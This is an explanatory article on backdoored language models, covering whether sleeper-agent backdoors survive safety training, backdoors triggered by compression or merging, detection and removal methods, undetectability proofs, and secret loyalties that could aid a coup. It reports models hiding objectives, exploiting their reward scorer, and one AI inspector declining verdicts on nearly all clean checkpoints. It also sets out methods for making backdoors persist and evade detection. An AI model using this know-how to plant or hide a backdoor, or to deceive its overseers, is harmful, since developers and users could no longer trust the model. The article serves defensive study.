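| Model | How the backdoor was installed | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Gone |
| 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Survived | Gone |
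| 8B | Distilled, Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Not distilled, Adam, less training | Survived | Survived |

Hubinger and colleagues found that distillation made backdoors harder to remove, but in the replication it made them easier to remove. The difference may be because the original distilled data apparently also contained more copies of the payload. It is harder to explain why the most durable backdoor in the table came from the model with the least installation training, since longer installation generally made backdoors more durable.

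A backdoor that seems to be gone may still be in the weights. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in training on helpful answers and reappeared as the same training continued. A developer who tested the model while the backdoor had faded would have concluded that it was gone, even if they knew the trigger.

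Larger training steps removed backdoors much more effectively, and tripling their size cut the number of steps needed by more than a factor of ten, but the models lost some ability on standard benchmarks. On the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, a very aggressive version of pirate training halved the backdoor's success rate but also lowered the score on a mathematics test by more than 20 percent.

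The replication therefore refutes the strong claim that no ordinary fine-tuning stops a sleeper agent. The researchers also removed backdoors from three models built by others by training them only on helpful answers, with little loss of ability. But this method, the closest of those tested to standard safety training, failed on four of the five models in the table. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether it works on their model.

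### Coding agents and the effect of clean training

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied a more practical case in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, in which a developer downloads a poisoned model and trains it to fix software. The developer's training data was all clean. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the payload was a command that sends a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. Each figure comes from 100 triggered situations.

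| Model | Before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor behaviour, and reinforcement learning left most of the remainder in place, possibly because the reward depends on solving clean tasks and a command that never appears during those tasks can't lower it. In a variant with the trigger at the earliest possible point, the 30B model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning, but with 100 trials the increase may be due to chance.

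Zhan and colleagues explain survival with an approximation for a single step of clean training:

*L*(after) ≈ *L*(before) − *η* × (*b* · *c*)

Here *L* is the backdoor loss, which is low when the model strongly favours the payload on triggered inputs, and *η* is the step size. The lists *b* and *c* give the direction in which each weight must move to increase the backdoor loss and the clean-task loss, respectively. When the two directions broadly agree, their product *b* · *c* is positive, and clean training strengthens the backdoor as a side effect. Clean training weakens the backdoor when the product is negative. Whether the backdoor survives should therefore depend on how strong it is at the start and how well *b* and *c* agree during later training.

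To test this, the researchers built variants of one model that differed mainly in backdoor strength. After fine-tuning, the weakest backdoor kept a 23 percent success rate and the strongest up to 95 percent. The researchers then adjusted the poisoned models before release to improve strength and fit. They used their own clean examples because they assumed the attacker could not see the developer's data. The final success rate rose from 7 to 22 percent on the 3B model, from 20 to 76 percent on the 7B and from 8 to 36 percent on the 30B.

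However, this attack was far from stealthy. The clean 30B model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks, and planting the original backdoor cut that to 20, so any developer who compared the two would have rejected the poisoned one. The clean versions of the smaller models solved none of the tasks, so they provide no evidence on whether a better-hidden backdoor would last as long.

### Why the results differ

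How strong the later training is, and how closely it matches what the model already does, can explain some of the disagreement. A sleeper agent already answers ordinary questions helpfully, so more training on helpful answers may do little to the weights that produce the backdoor behaviour. Training a model to talk like a pirate changes every reply, and the replication researchers suspect that the change extends to prompts containing the trigger.

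Huang and colleagues found a similar effect in agents built on a model with 8 billion weights. Training in a second, known backdoor with a different trigger and payload erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors. Sometimes the old trigger survived but produced the new payload. When the researchers then trained the model to ignore the second trigger, almost all the remaining original backdoors stopped working too, although there were still signs inside the model that it recognised their triggers.

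Model size does not reliably predict how well an attack will work. Attack success rose with size in the poisoned-pretraining study, showed no clear trend among the coding agents, and if anything fell with size in the Llama replication. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several published attacks under common conditions and also found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. A backdoor that reportedly spread between languages almost perfectly in larger models failed completely in models of 1 to 4 billion weights.

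Earlier studies had already shown that backdoors can survive later training. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) introduced RIPPLe, which poisons a language model so that the backdoor survives fine-tuning for a new task. It penalises conflict between the poisoning and the expected fine-tuning, which is the same idea as the product *b* · *c*. In one test, the triggers were company names, which made a model that judges the tone of a text rate it as positive. *BadEncoder* (2021) poisoned image encoders, networks that turn pictures into numerical summaries. Several classifiers built on one poisoned encoder all inherited its backdoors. Developers often train only a small classifier on top of the encoder, which leaves the poisoned weights unchanged.

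### Backdoors that appear after compression or merging

Some backdoors do nothing until the user changes the model. An attacker can design a backdoor that quantisation switches on, for example, although quantisation disabled most of the edits that Dabholkar and colleagues' agents made.

The trick works because many numbers round to the same value. If the compressed copy keeps one decimal place, a malicious weight of 0.52 becomes 0.5, and so does 0.47. The attacker trains a malicious model, works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value, and then trains the bad behaviour out of the full-precision model while staying within those ranges. The published file behaves well, but when the user compresses it, rounding gives the same numbers as it would have given for the malicious model.

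*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) demonstrated similar backdoors in classifiers. Their success rates were 0.4 to 22 percent at full precision and 94 to 100 percent after quantisation. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) used the range method on language models, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a popular family of compressed formats, across three models and nine number types.

In *AGENTQ* (2026), an agent made the attacker's tool call in all ten runs of a compressed copy and in none at 16-bit precision. The compressed agent made both this call and the legitimate one even on a harmless request without the trigger phrase. Compression was effectively the trigger, so a few ordinary tests of the compressed copy would have exposed the attack, but tests of the published file would not have.

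An attacker can plant a backdoor through an adapter, a small file of weight changes that a user adds to a model to specialise it, without supplying the main model. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to react to the rounding errors that appear when someone compresses, or quantises, a trusted, unaltered model. One adapter for screening content correctly flagged a banned category at full precision but passed it as safe after compression. The attack worked across five quantisation methods, and the attacker did not have to know which settings the user would choose. The researchers recommend testing an adapter together with the compressed model that will run.

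Merging, in which users combine the weights of several fine-tuned models to get one model with all their skills, creates a similar problem. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, showed that a merged model can inherit a backdoor from a single malicious component. That backdoor already works before merging, so someone who knew the trigger could find it in the component. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant until the uploaded model is merged. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack that needs no trigger phrase, in which models that are each safe on their own combine into one that has lost its safety training.

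## Whether a backdoor can be found, removed or ruled out

Someone who has downloaded a checkpoint may want to detect a backdoor, remove it, or show that there isn't one. These are different tasks. A detector that misses one poisoned model in ten can find many backdoors, but it can't rule one out. A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without knowing it was there.

### Searching for the trigger or for odd weights

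Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, searches, for each class, for the smallest change to the pixels that makes the network put every test picture in that class. A network without a backdoor usually needs a large change before it classifies every traffic sign as a speed limit sign. If someone has trained the network to give that answer whenever a picture contains a yellow square, adding a small yellow square is enough. Neural Cleanse flags a network when one class needs an unusually small change.

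*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) notes that this search works on small patches but can miss a trigger spread across the whole picture, such as a slight warp. A later method, FeatureRE, searches the network's internal signals instead of the pixels. Language models are harder to search because a program can't adjust a word by a tiny amount as it can a pixel, and because the payload may be a long command instead of one of a few classes.

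The main alternative is weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It often relies on a reference set of models known to be clean or poisoned.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested both approaches in its TrojAI programme. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen. The main score was AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

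Trigger search was arguably the more successful approach, especially on larger models. In four rounds on image classifiers, one team's trigger search scored between 0.90 and 0.92. Weight analysis was faster and did best on small models with a reference set, but was much less effective on large ones. Detectors also needed substantial rework to move from images to text.

Two teams scored 1.00 in an April 2024 round on language models, but that round used fixed strings as triggers and payloads, and the organisers admitted only poisoned models whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. Their warning is about subtler triggers, such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, so it doesn't contradict the two teams' scores.

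The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, gave entrants the payloads and asked them to recover the triggers. The best entries found text that produced the payload almost every time, but scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the planted triggers (Maloyan and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). Many strings besides the attacker's can set off the same output, so someone who finds and blocks one may leave the planted trigger working.

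### Removing a backdoor

Fine-pruning, introduced in 2018, deletes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary data and then fine-tunes the network on clean examples. This method suits BadNets, where the targets would be the neurons that respond to the sticker. The dormant neurons that Lazarus edits are also candidates for pruning, but Zeng and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove any particular pruning rule would remove the payload.

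TrojAI compared simple weight pruning with a method that corrects a network's internal signals while it runs. It tested both methods on poisoned and clean image classifiers.

| Method | Attack still works | Ordinary accuracy, poisoned networks | Ordinary accuracy, clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Signal correction | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Pruning did the most harm to clean networks, a serious drawback for a user who doesn't know whether a model is poisoned. Signal correction did far better, but its designers trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned with patch triggers, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of backdoor. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem, since some of the backdoor may remain after treatment.

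### The Goldwasser theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some auditors cannot detect some backdoors, however good their detectors become, provided that standard assumptions in cryptography hold.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get the answer it wants on any application by making a slight change, such as to the last digits of the amount requested. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the company's model from an honestly trained one.

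In one construction, the company adds a digital signature check to the model. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. If part of the application is a valid signature of the rest, the check overrides the model's normal answer.

In a toy version with very small numbers, a public formula turns everything in an application except the cents into a number from 0 to 32. For one customer, the result is 4. The model cubes the cents, divides by 33, and approves the loan if the remainder is 4. The company's secret key is the exponent 7. The company raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. The customer therefore asks for $5,000.16. The model computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33, gets a remainder of 4, and approves the loan.

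Anyone could break this version by trying all 33 possibilities, and about one honest application in 33 would pass by accident. With full-size keys, forging a signature would take an impractical amount of computing, and accidental matches would almost never happen. A bank could then test the model for years without finding an input where it differs from the honest model. Even a customer who had seen other people's signed applications could not sign a new one.

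This construction works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. But the proof of undetectability covers only auditors who can query the model but not inspect it. Someone who can inspect the weights might notice the signature check, although they still could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

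The backdoor can also resist further training. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network with enough redundancy that changing any single weight does not affect its output. Ordinary training changes a weight only when doing so affects the output, so it leaves such a network unchanged. A developer would probably notice a model that could not learn at all, so an attacker would have to protect only the backdoor and leave the rest of the network trainable.

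### When the auditor can see the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable to auditors with full access to the model, but only for restricted kinds of model. One of these has a single hidden layer of random weights, and training sets only the weights that combine the layer's outputs. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution with a pattern set by a secret key. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of each of the hidden layer's outputs, which reverses the model's decision.

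Telling these weights from ordinary random ones would be as hard as solving certain lattice problems that also underlie post-quantum cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions. The researchers gave a similar construction for another one-layer network, based on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph. Both results hold even if the auditor has the training data.

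The lattice version hides the backdoor but gives its owner no special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides.

Later papers cover more kinds of model, each with its own restriction:

- Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover any neural network whose developer scrambles it before release with indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique makes programs with the same behaviour impossible to tell apart by their code. It is far too slow for practical use, and honest developers would have to use it too.
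- Choudhary and colleagues cover pretrained image classifiers. They hide a faint signal in the final layers under random noise, and prove that the result is hard to tell from the same classifier with noise alone. An auditor who has the original classifier, without the noise, faces an easier task than the one in the proof.
- Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks with a fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs, and later layers that can't stretch or shrink distances much. For large enough networks, even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor. The key makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, but it doesn't let the attacker choose that output.

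When Choudhary and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 93.5 to 99.6 percent of triggered images, and three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, did only slightly better than guessing. The attack also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by up to 8.5 percentage points, which a user who knew the original score might notice.

The full-access proofs show that no detector can work for every model. None of them covers a language model released in the ordinary way, so a sleeper agent or a Lazarus edit may still be detectable.

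An attacker who can only poison data also has less power than the signature construction suggests. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved this for backdoors that a model learns only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model a rule for which inputs count as triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, as a secure signature check is, poisoning can't install it. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which are hard to get before an attack. The result also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor, because it only concerns reconstructing the trigger rule.

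### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

The usual reply to the theorem is that a defender may not need to detect a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that make a model safe whether or not it has one, and compares them to washing hands without first checking for germs.

The simplest illustration is a program that adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of sums. To find 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 27 + 60 and 45 − 60. The answers are 87 and 85. The user then asks for 87 + 85 and gets 72, the right answer. This method almost never involves asking for 27 + 45 itself. Each attempt needs three correct answers, so it succeeds about 61 percent of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer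 makes an error very unlikely.

This works because the answer to one addition question is related in a known way to the answers to others. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple logical rules such as shallow decision trees. The proofs assume nothing about the suspect model except a level of accuracy that the user can check. But nobody knows a formula of this kind for writing software or judging photographs.

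For image classifiers, the 2022 paper proposes running the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the outputs. This disables triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and raising the noise makes the model less accurate.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) finds a more general limit. If an attack must work for a randomly chosen trigger, defending against it is sometimes easier than learning the task from scratch, but it is impossible for models complex enough to support obfuscation.

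Users can also use controls outside the model to limit the damage a backdoored AI agent could do. Zeng and colleagues recommend denying agents access to passwords and production systems and requiring approval before they run consequential commands.

### Probes and scanners

A probe is a simple test applied to a model's internal signals while it runs. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers built one from the difference between a sleeper agent's signals when it answered yes and when it answered no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated prompts on which the model would misbehave from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.99, and building it didn't require knowing the trigger. The researchers cautioned that the way they had planted the backdoors might have made the signal unusually clear.

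TrojAI researchers built probes from examples with known triggers. The probes' average AUC was 0.998 for models trained with the payload immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the payload could come anywhere later. Either kind of probe can raise an alarm when a trigger appears, but it can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared yet.

Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, looks for the trigger before anyone uses the model. Poisoned language models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner prompts the model with special formatting tokens, which can make it repeat some of those examples. The scanner then picks out suspicious phrases. A phrase scores highly if the model attends to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and if the phrase makes the output much more predictable. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger,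 because part of one is often enough to activate a backdoor.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reported a low false-positive rate. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the response varies, as it does with insecure code. It would probably also work poorly on a backdoor that someone wrote directly into the weights, because the model would have no poisoned training examples to repeat.

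Zeng and colleagues had AI agents help build a detector for Lazarus edits. It measures five features of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer, such as whether a neuron's weights are unusually large and whether its output points towards one token. On test models, it caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4 percent) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7 percent). All the edited checkpoints came from the same three base models and the same family of edits, so the detector may do worse on other attacks.

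The researchers also asked two AI models to inspect each checkpoint directly. GPT-6 Astra identified 73 percent of the edited checkpoints but declined to give a verdict on 99 percent of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93 percent of the clean checkpoints but also 41 percent of the edited ones.

### Why most flags would be false

A false-positive rate of 9.7 percent is too high if poisoned models are rare. Nobody knows how rare they are on model hubs, so suppose that 1 checkpoint in 1,000 has a Lazarus edit, and that a hub scans 100,000 checkpoints with the detector.

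| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 91 | 9,668 |
| Passed | 9 | 90,232 |

Only 91 of the 9,759 flagged models, or 0.9 percent, are poisoned, so a hub that removed every flagged model would remove more than a hundred clean ones for each poisoned one. The detector is more useful when a model passes, because the chance that the model is poisoned falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,500.

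The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent for half the flagged models to actually have a backdoor. Researchers would have to test a detector on about 3,300 clean models without a single false alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is that low.

Dabholkar and colleagues reported a better result on their own TrojanMaxxing edits. An AI agent that could read the weights but not run the model flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. The test was small, and the paper doesn't give the number of clean models. If they were the five unedited originals, an underlying false-positive rate as high as 45 percent would still be consistent with no false alarms. The result shows that these edits leave detectable traces in the weights, but a hub couldn't use it to estimate how many of its flags would be right.

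### What a signature proves

A publisher can also use a private key to sign a checkpoint's fingerprint, a short string that changes if any weight changes. Anyone can then check that the key's holder approved exactly these weights. A signed record can add the model's history, including the base model and each round of fine-tuning.

Signing helps against outsiders, because someone who edits a well-known model and uploads the result can't sign it as the original developer. A user who has the signed base model can also compare it with the uploaded file. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas a Lazarus edit changes a few groups of weights a lot. Checks have to continue after download, since an attacker may alter the weights later.

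A signed model can still have a backdoor. If the signer planted it, the signature is valid but the model's recorded history may be false. If the signer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, the signature may be valid and the history accurate.

A stronger option is a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran an agreed program on agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues' attack on random-weight networks would pass this check, because the attacker runs the agreed program and tampers only with the random numbers, so the customer would have to verify those as well. Such proofs suit a customer who is only renting computers, but they are much less useful to one who relies on the trainer to decide how to build the model.

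### Secret loyalties

Signatures and records offer the least protection when the attackers work for the developer. Such insiders could train a frontier model to serve them covertly, which is known as a secret loyalty. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that such a model could help a small group seize power. If governments and armed forces came to depend on the model, the insiders could influence all of them at once. A model that helped build its successors might also pass the loyalty on to them.

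Insiders may control the training data, the safety tests and the signing key, so they can get around checks that would stop an outsider. They may not need many accomplices. Zeng and colleagues treat an employee with write access to the weights as a realistic attacker, and TrojanMaxxing showed that an AI agent can edit them.

Such edits still fall well short of a secret loyalty, since they produce only a fixed command or a fixed answer. A loyal model would have to recognise its owners' interests in unforeseen situations, act on them competently, and otherwise behave normally through testing and further training. Behaviour that broad may be harder to install and may give colleagues more chances to notice something odd. It may also be harder to scan for, since Microsoft's method works best on fixed responses.

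Anthropic researchers tested a related problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. This is encouraging for auditors with full access, but the teams knew there was something to find, and insiders hiding a loyalty in a model would have good reason to withhold or falsify the training data.
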